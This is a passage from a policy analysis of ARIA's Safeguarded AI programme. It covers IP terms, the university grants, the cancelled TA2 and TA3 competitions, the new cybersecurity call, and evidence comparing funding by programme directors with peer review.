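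By April 2025, ARIA had dropped any fixed rule on IP for the main phase of TA2, and in its call for the first phase it asked applicants to propose their own (ARIA, 2025). In the call for the main phase, ARIA offered its standard terms as the default and asked applicants when they would patent an invention, keep it secret or release it. Applicants also had to explain how they would stop IP from leaving the organisation through, for example, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. Universities could not host TA2 directly, but they could help to create a separate non-profit organisation for it. ARIA later cancelled TA2 in this form.

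For TA3, ARIA (2024) kept its usual terms, so teams owned the models and control systems they built for particular industries. It also asked for a non-commercial licence to use their data in TA1 and TA2 research. A university working with an electricity company would need the company's permission before granting this licence. ARIA let teams mark some information as confidential to the programme, so nobody could pass it to outsiders without the source's consent.

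In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA is offering several teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams own the software and any tools they make, but must publish all their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check what they have proved. ARIA says it is still accepting applications on a rolling basis.

If a team has taken no steps towards commercialising or deploying its software within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. This is a risk for academics, who often move on to a new project once they have published. ARIA does not define "steps", so a university would be wise to start talks with a possible user before the project ends and keep a record of them. A university with no commercial plans can release the code itself. ARIA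 will not negotiate the funding terms in this call, which makes special clauses much harder to obtain.

### What the research councils require

The councils' standard terms on IP are much shorter. Unless the parties agree otherwise, UKRI leaves IP with whichever party generates it, and requires partners to set out their rights in a collaboration agreement. The university must ensure that everyone involved makes every reasonable effort to use the results to benefit society and the economy.

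Under UKRI's standard terms, the university can follow its own spin-out policy unless its award letter adds a restriction. The terms do not limit the university's shares or royalties, give inventors the first chance to license, fix prices for government, or impose a fee on foreign income.

UKRI can, in individual cases that it does not define, keep ownership of the IP or assign it to a third party, and arrange for its exploitation in the interests of the country and the university. ARIA can request ownership in some circumstances under its Standard Grant, but the conditions do not oblige the university to agree. UKRI's written terms therefore give it a stronger claim than ARIA to a university's results. The terms do not show how often UKRI has used this power, and a university is more likely to encounter ARIA's routine conditions than this power.

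Council grants require researchers to publish, but ARIA's standard conditions do not. Grant holders must follow UKRI's open access policy, which since April 2022 has required journal articles to be free to read as soon as they are published, normally under a CC-BY licence. They must also share their research data in line with UKRI's policies, but they do not need to notify UKRI before they publish.

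These policies require less openness than the TA1 terms, because UKRI's standard terms contain no general rule that researchers must release software under an open licence. With a council grant, the proof-checking group could publish a paper about its method while the university licensed the code to a company, though the group would still have to share any data covered by UKRI's policies. In TA1.2, the group would have to release the code under an open licence.

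### Who gains and who loses

Researchers who start companies gain most from ARIA's equity limit. In the earlier example, in which investors end up with 40% of a company that sells for £50 million, a university that began with 20% would receive £6 million. If it began with 10%, ARIA's maximum, it would receive £3 million and the founders would receive £3 million more. Researchers who do not join the company could lose a little, because many universities share their licensing income with inventors and departments.

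No formal response from universities to ARIA's terms has been found, but a technology transfer office has several reasons to object. Most spin-outs fail, so the office relies on income from a few successes to pay for the rest, and ARIA limits that income. The office also has to pay for patents after ARIA's funding ends, and if it takes the royalty, it cannot recover that cost through an upfront fee. Its staff may have to track a licensee's ownership for years in case the foreign fee becomes due.

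ARIA wants to encourage inventor-led start-ups and give them more reason to grow. It funds the research in full, which is a fair reason to limit the university's return on that research. But a university that spends its own money on patents and on finding customers is taking a separate risk. ARIA partly allows for this by excluding separately provided services from the limits.

The case for the limits is strongest for software start-ups, whose founders do much of the work after leaving the university. It is weaker for licences to large established companies, which do not need protection from the university's technology transfer office. ARIA could meet most of this objection by allowing universities to charge such companies upfront fees.

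In TA1, the university cannot charge for the code, so it gives up more than it would have under the equity limit. The loss is small for much of the theoretical work, since few people would have paid for a theorem. It is larger for the professional-quality software in TA1.2, which a company might otherwise have licensed. Outside users gain the most, because they can use the software for free and check it for mistakes.

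The open licences also give researchers some protection if ARIA ends their project early. A postdoc who loses their job at month 12 can take the published code to another university and continue the work, whereas they would need a licence from their former employer to use proprietary code.

When results are open, the UK gives up the foreign fee and its companies get no special access. The country may still benefit from having the people who know the software best, especially if they stay to start companies or advise the government. ARIA would collect little from the foreign fee unless a product sold very well. If the aim is for other countries to trust the same safety checks, the open terms are probably worth more to the UK than the lost fee income.

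## What happened to university teams in Safeguarded AI

ARIA changed Safeguarded AI a great deal in the programme's second year, mainly by cancelling competitions that did not yet have winners. It stopped the £18 million TA2 award and dropped a planned second round of TA3. It let existing TA1 and TA3 projects run to their scheduled end, so universities kept the grants they already held but lost the chance to win the cancelled funding.

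### The university awards

ARIA funded 22 theory projects under TA1.1, and universities lead 16 of them. Companies, other research organisations and independent researchers lead the rest. In TA1.4, which covers the social questions, ARIA funded six teams, two of them at universities. The University of Oxford also has a project on AI in business processes. This project almost certainly belongs to TA3, because ARIA's call for that area listed business processes as a possible application.

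The table leaves out TA1.2 and TA1.3, where ARIA mainly wanted software organisations. The status of the TA1.1 projects comes from the September 2026 version of ARIA's *Funded projects*.

| Area | University and lead researchers | Project | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Edinburgh (Ohad Kammar) | Core representation underlying safeguarded AI | Closed |
| TA1.1 | UCL (Fabio Zanasi) | String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Closed |
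| TA1.1 | UCL and Cornell (Alexandra Silva) | Automated reasoning for randomised distributed systems | Closed |
| TA1.1 | Oxford (Nobuko Yoshida) | Probabilistic protocols for autonomous processes | Closed |
| TA1.1 | Oxford (Alessandro Abate) | Formal certification of AI agents | Active |
| TA1.1 | Oxford (Sam Staton) | Categorical probability for safe AI | Active |
| TA1.1 | York (Radu Calinescu) | Stochastic modelling, verification and synthesis | Active |
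| TA1.1 | Southampton/Heriot-Watt (Ekaterina Komendantskaya) and Strathclyde (Robert Atkey) | Quantitative logic for verified machine learning | Active |
| TA1.1 | Pisa (Filippo Bonchi) | Monoidal coalgebraic metrics | Active |
| TA1.1 | Tallinn (Amar Hadzihasanovic) | Multimodal Petri nets | Active |
| TA1.1 | Tallinn (Pawel Sobocinski) | String diagrammatic probabilistic logic | Active |
| TA1.1 | Bristol (Alex Kavvos) | Event structures as world models | Active |
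| TA1.1 | Birmingham (Mirco Giacobbe) | Supermartingale certificates for temporal logic | Active |
| TA1.1 | Sussex (Fernando Rosas) | World models at several scales | Active |
| TA1.1 | Manchester (Nicola Gambino) | Profunctors as a unified semantics | Active |
| TA1.1 | Kent (Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard) | Modal types for probabilistic programs | Active |
| TA1.4 | Birmingham (Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe), with the CISPA Helmholtz Center | Privacy-preserving AI safety verification | Not given |
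| TA1.4 | Warwick (Markus Brill) | Combining people's safety preferences | Not given |
| TA3 | Oxford (Nobuko Yoshida, Dave Parker) | Large-scale validation of business process AI | Due to end by March 2026 |

ARIA's lists do not give the value of each award, but we can calculate rough averages from its budgets. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, put the TA1.4 budget at £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months. Six equal shares would be about £567,000 each. In the first phase of TA3, ARIA planned to divide £5.4 million among about ten teams, an average of about £540,000 each. Actual awards may have been much larger or smaller, especially as some TA3 projects were part-time.

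ARIA does not explain what it means by "closed", but the four closed university projects probably finished on schedule. The programme began in mid-2024, so some grants would have reached their end dates by September 2026. When ARIA changed programme director, it also said that TA1 contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. It has not reported ending any of these grants early.

### The task for the theory teams

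ARIA asked the 22 academic teams in TA1.1 to define the programme's common language, or languages, in a single dissertation-length document. This was an unusual request, because academic teams would normally publish separate papers and leave someone else to reconcile them.

The Manchester, Kent and Tallinn projects would be hard to reconcile. Manchester's project uses profunctors. A relation records whether two things are connected, and a profunctor generalises this by recording all the ways they are connected. Profunctors could help link models written in different mathematical styles. Kent's project is about types, the labels that programming languages use to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. More elaborate types can also track quantities, such as how much of a resource a program uses.

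One Tallinn project uses string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. The other uses Petri nets, in which tokens move around a network to show how several processes run at once. Teams might describe the same electricity grid in these different ways, but one team can't make much use of another's proof until someone works out how to translate it.

Giacobbe's TA1.1 project at Birmingham is closer to the guarantee that Safeguarded AI set out to provide. It concerns supermartingale certificates, which put a limit on the probability that a system ever does something dangerous. The basic version needs a function V that gives every state of the system a number, subject to three conditions:

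- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every dangerous state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most V(start), the value of V in the system's starting state. Suppose V(start) is one in a million. If the chance of reaching a state where V is at least 1 were greater than that, the average value of V would have to rise above one in a million, which the third condition rules out.

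For the grid, a dangerous state would be a frequency outside the permitted range. Finding a suitable V may be very hard, and ARIA wants AI to search for one. A small, trusted program then only has to check that the conditions hold. The basic version covers "never enter this state", but engineers also want guarantees such as "after any disturbance, the frequency eventually returns to normal". Temporal logic is a language for stating such guarantees precisely, and the Birmingham project aims to provide certificates for them.

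It is difficult to tell how much of the teams' published work ARIA's money made possible. *Neural model checking* (2024), by Giacobbe and three colleagues, is on ARIA's current reading list, but it came out so early in the programme that most of the work probably predates the grant. An April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead TA1.1 projects outside universities, is more likely to have resulted from ARIA's funding. It is about how to combine Lyapunov functions when a large system consists of smaller ones. Engineers use these functions to show that a system settles down after a disturbance.

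In May 2026, ARIA still said it aimed to deliver the reference definition of the common languages. Four university theory teams had closed by September. If ARIA had not combined their work with the rest by then, it would have to rely on the remaining teams, or on the goodwill of former grant holders, to finish the job.

### Oxford's applied project

Oxford researchers had a more practical task in the business-process project. University of Oxford (2025) announced it in April 2025, with two research associates working under Yoshida and Parker. According to the university's longer account, the team planned to build probabilistic models of business processes and analyse them with PRISM, an established verification toolset. It would then compare automated systems with safety benchmarks and work with industry to try the method in practice.

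For example, a hospital might use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The researchers could model how patients arrive, how long treatment takes and how often the AI misjudges a case. PRISM could then calculate the probability that an urgent patient waits more than an hour. The researchers would need reliable data from the hospital to build the model.

ARIA asked TA3 teams to prepare for tools that did not exist yet by drafting models by hand, producing test problems of increasing difficulty, and finding data and a plausible route to deployment. According to ARIA, HASH, a start-up with another TA3 project, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built a library of models. Work like this takes a lot of time with future users, and academics may find it harder to publish than a theorem.

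Yoshida and Parker welcomed ARIA's support for "rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". Researchers seldom criticise a new funder in a press release, so their comment is little evidence of what it was like to work under the grant. Oxford's two accounts also describe plans rather than results.

### How ARIA cancelled TA2

TA2 was to train the AI systems that would draft models and find proofs. ARIA's early plan was a short first phase followed by a single £18 million grant. The winner would need strong governance to keep its decisions in line with the programme's public purpose. Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher and the programme's scientific director, would support the work.

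ARIA opened the first phase in April 2025. According to ARIA, this phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA planned to give the £18 million to one non-profit. Teams that had not taken part in the first phase could also apply for the second, which had a deadline of 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

Dalrymple described what happened next in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive at the time.

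His main reason was that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and said the last four or five leading models had all followed the same trend. A specialist team would spend years developing abilities that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire anyway. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million to TA1, to build better tools for those models to use.

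The argument is strong for a programme that wants to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. If a company's next model can find proofs as well as a specially trained one, the specialist team has little to add. Depending on companies for the AI is still a risk, since they can change their prices or withdraw a model. ARIA reduces this risk by having a separate program check the proofs, so its teams can switch models without trusting the new one.

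Stopping early also saved applicants from waiting months for a probable rejection. But some had presumably spent much of the summer on their proposals, and only the first-phase teams had ARIA funding for that work. Dalrymple said he was grateful that ARIA could act so quickly, but applicants might have been less pleased, particularly any academics who had postponed other plans to help set up the new non-profit.

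### From TA3 to cybersecurity

Some secondary accounts say that ARIA changed both areas in November 2025 and dropped £8.4 million of TA3 funding. The date is roughly right for TA2. The interview appeared in November, although Dalrymple's remark that applications were close to closing suggests he made the decision around the 1 October deadline.

TA3 changed later. ARIA wrote in its TA3 notice that the TA2 announcement came "late last year", so the notice dates from 2026. ARIA also said that the first-phase projects, which were due to finish at the end of March, would continue to their scheduled completion, so it probably published the notice before then.

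The £8.4 million was ARIA's planned budget for a second TA3 competition, which it never opened. ARIA gave that figure in the summary of its 2024 call but gave £8.2 million later in the same document. It had expected to choose two to four teams, so each might have received between £2 million and £4 million. ARIA confirmed in 2026 that it would not hold the competition, but did not say how much money was involved.

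Together, the two cancelled competitions had planned budgets of about £26 million, nearly 45% of the programme's £59 million. Most of this money stayed in the programme. ARIA reassigned TA2's £18 million to TA1, and its new cybersecurity call had a budget of £20 million, more than twice what it had planned for the second phase of TA3.

ARIA gave two reasons for changing TA3. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through carefully controlled applications, with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be false. In its revised thesis, ARIA added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA would instead help society withstand the effects of powerful AI, starting with cyberattacks.

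The change almost reversed which academics were eligible. In 2024, ARIA told specialists in verified software that their field was outside TA3's focus, because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA wanted physical applications such as energy and transport, and planned a separate call open to software. Two years later, verified software was at the centre of the new applications area, while a group modelling power networks had no second phase to enter. ARIA may return to physical systems and is considering another applications call in 2027, but that would be too late for an energy researcher whose contract ended in March 2026.

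ARIA renamed the areas as well. TA1 is now "Tooling" instead of "Scaffolding", and the former TA3 is now TA2, "Applications". A university that refers to "TA2 funding" in a job application or annual report therefore needs to give the year.

### Which projects stopped

ARIA's decisions affected teams differently depending on how far they had got:

| Part of the programme | Position when ARIA changed course | Outcome |
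|---|---|---|
| TA1 projects | Running under signed agreements | No change to contracts, funding or objectives |
| TA2, first phase | Teams had been paid to write proposals | The competition they were preparing for ended |
| TA2, second phase | ARIA had not selected a winner | Cancelled |
| TA3, first phase | Running under signed agreements | Continued to scheduled completion |
| TA3, second phase | ARIA had not opened the call | Cancelled |

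ARIA also considered extending a few TA3 projects that had made exceptional progress, though it did not name them. The Oxford team would have had good reason to ask for an extension, since the money for its two associates might otherwise have run out in March.

None of this amounts to ending a university's grant early, although ARIA has wide powers to do so. But the first phase of TA3 was a pilot, and its teams had been told they could bid for the next phase. A university left with good models and industrial partners but no money to continue would still lose out, even though ARIA had kept to its contract. Research councils also withdraw future opportunities, as EPSRC did when it paused some of its programme grants.

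The theory teams were better protected and may have benefited from the change. ARIA wanted their languages to cover more kinds of systems, including ordinary software and hardware. It also put an extra £18 million into TA1 as a whole, but did not say how much would go to universities.

The teams also had to get used to a new programme director when Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, so the handover was probably easier than most.

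### The cybersecurity call

In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA described "blue teams" that build and verify software and a separate "red team" that attacks everything they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify the software, one for the red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA must approve each new target.

A red team is useful even when the proof is correct, because a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. One of ARIA's suggested targets is the program that decides which devices can join a company's private network. A blue team might prove that the program gives access only to authorised devices. The red team could then take over a laptop whose access the company has withdrawn and test whether it can still reach the network. If it can, the specification probably didn't cover withdrawing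 access in enough detail.

The six-week timetable would have been unrealistic a few years ago. ARIA notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, nearly 60 times the labour a four-person team can supply in one build period. ARIA expects AI to make up much of the difference. It cites a 2025 test in which language models wrote verified code for 82% of problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Models have improved considerably since then.

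ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. It has since announced £22 million, slightly more than the original £20 million, for eight projects on proofs for production software and hardware. These projects appear to be the first results of this call.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the autumn deadline for later blue-team applications, with results due on 30 November. ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and may fund none in a given batch. In November, ARIA had not yet set dates for the next batch.

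### Whether the new call suits universities

A university would find it hard to recruit for one of these projects after winning the money. In the first round, ARIA planned to announce the results on 31 July and start work on 1 September. If a university took three months to hire someone, the first cycle would be over before they arrived. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people, so one vacancy could leave a team without a quarter to half of its staff. Groups that already employ experienced postdocs and can release them from other work therefore have an advantage.

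Late applicants also get less time, because all the projects must finish by the end of November 2027. A team that learned on 30 November 2026 that it had won, and signed within four weeks, could complete five cycles. If the next batch came three months later, its winners could complete about four. Few good postdocs would move city for an eight-month job unless the university could promise them something afterwards.

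Teaching would make the timetable harder to keep. A cycle starting on 1 September 2026 would reach its attack week in mid-October, soon after most universities begin their autumn term. The second attack week would be in early December, when lecturers may be setting exams or marking coursework. An academic could supervise the project then, but could not easily be one of its two full-time programmers. A university might need to pay someone else to teach.

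Doctoral students are an even worse fit. A student normally spends three or four years on a connected set of questions, whereas a blue team may change its target every eight weeks. The longest project lasts 15 months, less than a third of a four-year doctorate, so a student on this call cannot count on ARIA funding for the remaining years.

This could work for a student whose stipend comes from elsewhere if the thesis were about the method, such as how to tell whether an AI-written specification has missed something important. Each target would then be a new test of the method. The student would get several case studies in a year, along with red-team reports on what went wrong, and could discuss the specifications and proofs openly because ARIA requires teams to publish them.

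The university's finance office might also have doubts. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Seven cycles at that rate would cost £1.4 million, or 40% to 56% of a typical award. If ARIA paid quarterly in arrears, the university might have to cover more than £300,000 for computing alone before each payment.

Many academics would do better to join a team than to lead one. ARIA accepts partnerships between universities, companies and non-profits. A company could provide the engineers and run the eight-week cycles, while university researchers checked that the specifications matched what the team intended. ARIA would normally expect more than half of the work to happen in the UK, so the theory groups in Pisa and Tallinn would need a British partner or a strong case for an exception.

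The proof-checking group from the earlier examples would have a good subject for a bid, because ARIA wants teams to verify the programs that check proofs. But it would need a plan to get its software used, and ARIA will not fund tools without a finished security component. A group that only wanted to improve the underlying theory would do better to apply to a research council.

### Birmingham's TA1.4 project and a council award

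The closest match in the public figures is between Birmingham's privacy project in TA1.4 and an award under UKRI's call on explainable AI, both of which are about helping outsiders judge an AI system. The Birmingham team is studying how to verify that a system is safe without exposing private information. One established technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company convince a regulator that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Researchers on an explainable AI project would instead try to make the system's outputs easier to understand.

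The comparison is imperfect because Birmingham's figure is an average across TA1.4, while the council's is the maximum a project can cost under its call. The rows on reporting and changes also assume that each funder's standard conditions apply.

| | Birmingham, TA1.4 | UKRI explainable AI award |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About £567,000, if the six teams received equal shares | Up to £602,500 at FEC, of which UKRI normally pays £482,000 |
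| Length | Up to 18 months | Up to two years |
| University's contribution | None required | Normally £120,500 |
| Reporting | Quarterly report and meeting | Online record of outcomes; no routine quarterly review |
| Changes to the research | ARIA must agree in writing | University must consult UKRI about major changes |

On these figures, the ARIA project could spend about £31,000 a month and the council project about £25,000. The Birmingham team has to share its money with a German partner, so the university may have less to spend than this. The council project has six more months, which could be enough to finish a second paper or replace a postdoc who leaves.

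The quarterly meetings could help the Birmingham team if it meets the TA1.1 researchers whose proofs it hopes to keep private.

If a new AI model made part of either team's research unnecessary, as ARIA decided had happened with TA2, the Birmingham researchers would probably discuss it with ARIA at the next quarterly meeting. The council-funded researchers could decide for themselves whether to change their methods or carry on as planned.

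## Research on funding by programme directors and by peer review

The best evidence on programme directors comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency whose directors choose projects in much the same way as ARIA's. ARPA-E's directors often overruled their reviewers, and the projects they funded despite lower scores did about as well in the short term as the others they funded. Research on peer review suggests that reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones. None of these studies compared the results of the projects each method would have chosen from the same pool of proposals, so we cannot tell from them which method is better.

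### How ARPA-E's directors used reviewers' scores

ARPA-E, part of the US Department of Energy, first received money in 2009 and copied much of its approach from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its directors serve for three years, design their own programmes and recommend projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score every full proposal, so researchers can compare the directors' choices with a simple ranking by score.

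Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared programme directors' selections with peer review scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. A typical proposal had three reviews, each on a scale of one to five, and directors selected 31% of proposals. A proposal with a mean score one point higher was about 19 percentage points more likely to be selected. If directors had ranked proposals by score alone, the difference would have been about 47 percentage points.

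The researchers called a funded project "promoted" if its score was too low to win on ranking alone. In a programme that funded nine projects, for example, any winner outside the nine highest scores counted as promoted. Directors had promoted 55% of the projects completed by the end of 2015. If they had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%.

ARPA-E programme directors tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers. One enthusiastic review helped a proposal, and one hostile review did little harm if another reviewer was keen. Suppose three reviewers give one proof-checking proposal scores of 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 1. A funder that averages the scores would choose the first, but an ARPA-E director might well choose the second. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging works against novel ideas because they are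 less likely to please every reviewer.

Scores for technical merit and potential impact helped to predict which proposals won, but scores for the team's qualifications and management plan had little or no connection with the result. ARIA is similarly willing to fund a proposal that is outstanding in some respects and weaker in others. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than others with the same score, but this could be a coincidence, because the researchers tested 15 words and "creative" appeared in only 2% of reviews.

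Directors also differed in how often they chose projects against the ranking. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an evaluation by a committee of outside experts, reports that the share of such projects ran from about 30% in one programme to 91% in another. An applicant with mixed reviews would therefore have had a much better chance in some programmes than in others.

### How the promoted projects performed

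Goldstein and Kearney had results for 165 completed projects. Of these, 45% had produced at least one publication, 42% had led to a patent application, and 32% had shown some commercial progress, such as attracting private investment. Promoted projects did about as well as the rest on each measure.

The one warning sign was that projects that went ahead despite an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The harshest reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real problem that the director discounted. But this was one of 15 such comparisons, and one or two differences of this size could arise by chance.

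The sample is also too small to show that the two groups performed equally. Promoted projects were an estimated 5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The researchers could not see what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved if directors had funded them.

Averages could understate ARPA-E's value if one transformative technology outweighs many failures, as its supporters might argue. The oldest project in the data had begun only six years earlier, which is too soon to tell. Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

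Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether to let someone overrule evaluators' scores. The National Academies cite a randomised trial in which evaluators marked down highly novel research proposals, which supports giving someone that power. They also cite a study of hiring in which managers took on some people despite low test scores. Those employees were less likely to stay, which suggests that experts who overrule a score sometimes make worse choices than if they had followed it.

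### How often directors changed or ended projects

ARPA-E's directors meet each team every quarter, as ARIA's do, and rate the project green, yellow or red. Of the 440 completed projects that the National Academies examined, ARPA-E ended 25 (about 6%) early and changed the milestones of at least 45%. The second share is probably higher, because the agency's database recorded milestones that directors added or deleted but not those that only got a new date or target. Most changes were not punishments, and on average a project gained half a year and $0.2 million.

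The committee also worked out how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects at ARPA-E had improved by the next review, and some teams finished after several red quarters in a row. This suggests that a red rating from ARIA need not mean a university's project will fail, though the two agencies' ratings don't match exactly, because ARPA-E projects only had to be on track to be rated green.

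The 6% figure also gives a rough guide to the risk of hiring a postdoc for an ARIA project. In the earlier example, keeping the postdoc on after a termination at month 12 would cost the university £65,000. If ARIA ended projects as rarely as ARPA-E did, the average cost per project would be about £3,700. A large department could spread that across many grants, but a small one with a single ARIA project would still face the whole £65,000 if that project were terminated. ARIA may also end projects more often than ARPA-E did.

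Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's programme directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance, and changed timelines especially often. Projects that lost time or money later produced less than uncut projects of similar final size. The researchers see this as a sign that active management limits risk, but some of the cuts may themselves have reduced output by unsettling teams or causing staff to leave.

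A change of programme director seems to have done little harm at ARPA-E. About 70% of its projects had at least one such change, and the National Academies found no link with early termination or a poor final rating. This is mildly reassuring for the theory teams in Safeguarded AI, which also had a change of director. However, most of the changes at ARPA-E happened because a director's term had ended, and few probably coincided with a change of strategy as large as ARIA's.

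### Freedom to fail and close supervision

People often praise agencies like ARIA both for tolerating failure and for managing projects actively. These policies can conflict, because a researcher who expects the funder to stop a project after a bad year has a reason to choose a safer idea.

In a theory summarised by the National Academies, the economist Gustavo Manso argues that a funder seeking steady improvements to a known technology can reward short-term results and end failing projects quickly, but one that wants researchers to explore something new should tolerate early failure and give them a long time.

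Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested the idea in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which compared two groups of similarly accomplished biomedical scientists. One group was supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that gives its investigators long-term funding, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The other had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, whose review cycles were shorter and less forgiving. The Hughes investigators published high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their work moved further into new subjects. The researchers adjusted for past achievements, but the difference may partly reflect the charity's ability to spot promise that does not yet appear on a CV.

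This supports only part of ARIA's approach. ARIA tolerates failed experiments, but its quarterly reviews and go/no-go points allow less time for a slow start. The Hughes investigators chose their own questions, whereas ARIA's teams work on a question the director has chosen.

Council grants are closer to the Hughes model in that researchers can usually try a new method without defending it to anyone. But like the NIH grants that did worse, they last only a few years, after which the researcher has to win another competition. The study supports longer funding with fewer conditions, which neither ARIA's standard grant nor an ordinary council grant provides.

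### Whether reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

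This overstates the problem, because all 25 applications had won funding at the first or second attempt. Differences between strong applications are small, so ordinary variation between reviewers easily hides them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that agreement between reviewers can appear to vanish when researchers look only at the best proposals. Across the full range of applications to two US organisations, they estimated reliability above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means reviewers' scores reflect only differences between the proposals.

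*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the top-scoring ones only 33% to 35% of the time.

The largest recent study is from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and had enough information to analyse about two-thirds of them. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, because some of their errors cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

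kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

At Norway's national research council, the reliability of a single review (r) was 0.23. Three reviews of a proposal would therefore have a combined reliability of about 0.47, and the council would need 11 reviews to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Few funders could find 11 experts for every proposal.

Choosing more specialised reviewers might not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Disagreement was lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences and highest in the humanities, although the gap was modest. Reviewers might therefore agree a little more about a TA1.1 theory proposal than about a TA1.4 proposal on social questions.

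Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed about 15,000 reviews of 4,000 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council, which is part of UKRI. The correlation between two reviewers' scores was only about 0.2, close to the Norwegian figures. Reviewers nominated by applicants were too generous, yet a good review from one of them was strongly linked to winning funding.

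Jerrim and de Vries also found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding at the council from about 55% to about 25%, even if the other reviews were very good. This is probably the clearest difference between the two models, because at ARPA-E a single supporter could get a proposal funded even if others disliked it. A group with an unusual idea would generally do better under ARPA-E's approach, and a group with a solid idea that nobody objects to would do better under the council's.

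Peer reviewers can also agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* describes a European scheme in which experts, usually three per proposal, showed very high agreement even before they met to discuss it. The result is hard to compare with those of the other studies because the scoring methods differ.

Discussion can also make agreement look better than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported in their slides, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, that agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after members talked, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement between panels stayed around zero. Members had persuaded one another of views that a different panel would not have reached. The applications had already won funding, so panels would probably agree more about a normal mix of applications.

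UKRI's pilot of distributed peer review has so far produced stronger evidence on speed than on quality. Stafford calculated in *Distributed Peer Review* that repeating another trial of the method would be very unlikely to produce the same winners. He adds that two Dutch panels agreed more than chance would predict when they saw the same proposals. UKRI could learn more by giving some proposals to two separate groups of reviewers and publishing how often they chose the same ones.

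None of this shows that a programme director would judge proposals more accurately. If experts disagree so much, two directors would probably disagree too, and an applicant to ARIA faces only one of them. The better argument for a director is that someone has to choose despite the uncertainty, and a director can at least choose projects that work together.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree and still be right on average, and an earlier analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants gave this some support. According to the National Academies' summary, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after accounting for applicants' past records.

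Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, since weaker applications would rarely win today. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

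The two results are compatible because, with so many grants, researchers can detect a small average advantage that is nearly useless for predicting how any one project will turn out. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top two percentiles received more citations than the rest, so reviewers seem able to recognise a few exceptional proposals. But 17% of the grants with the best possible score had no citations.

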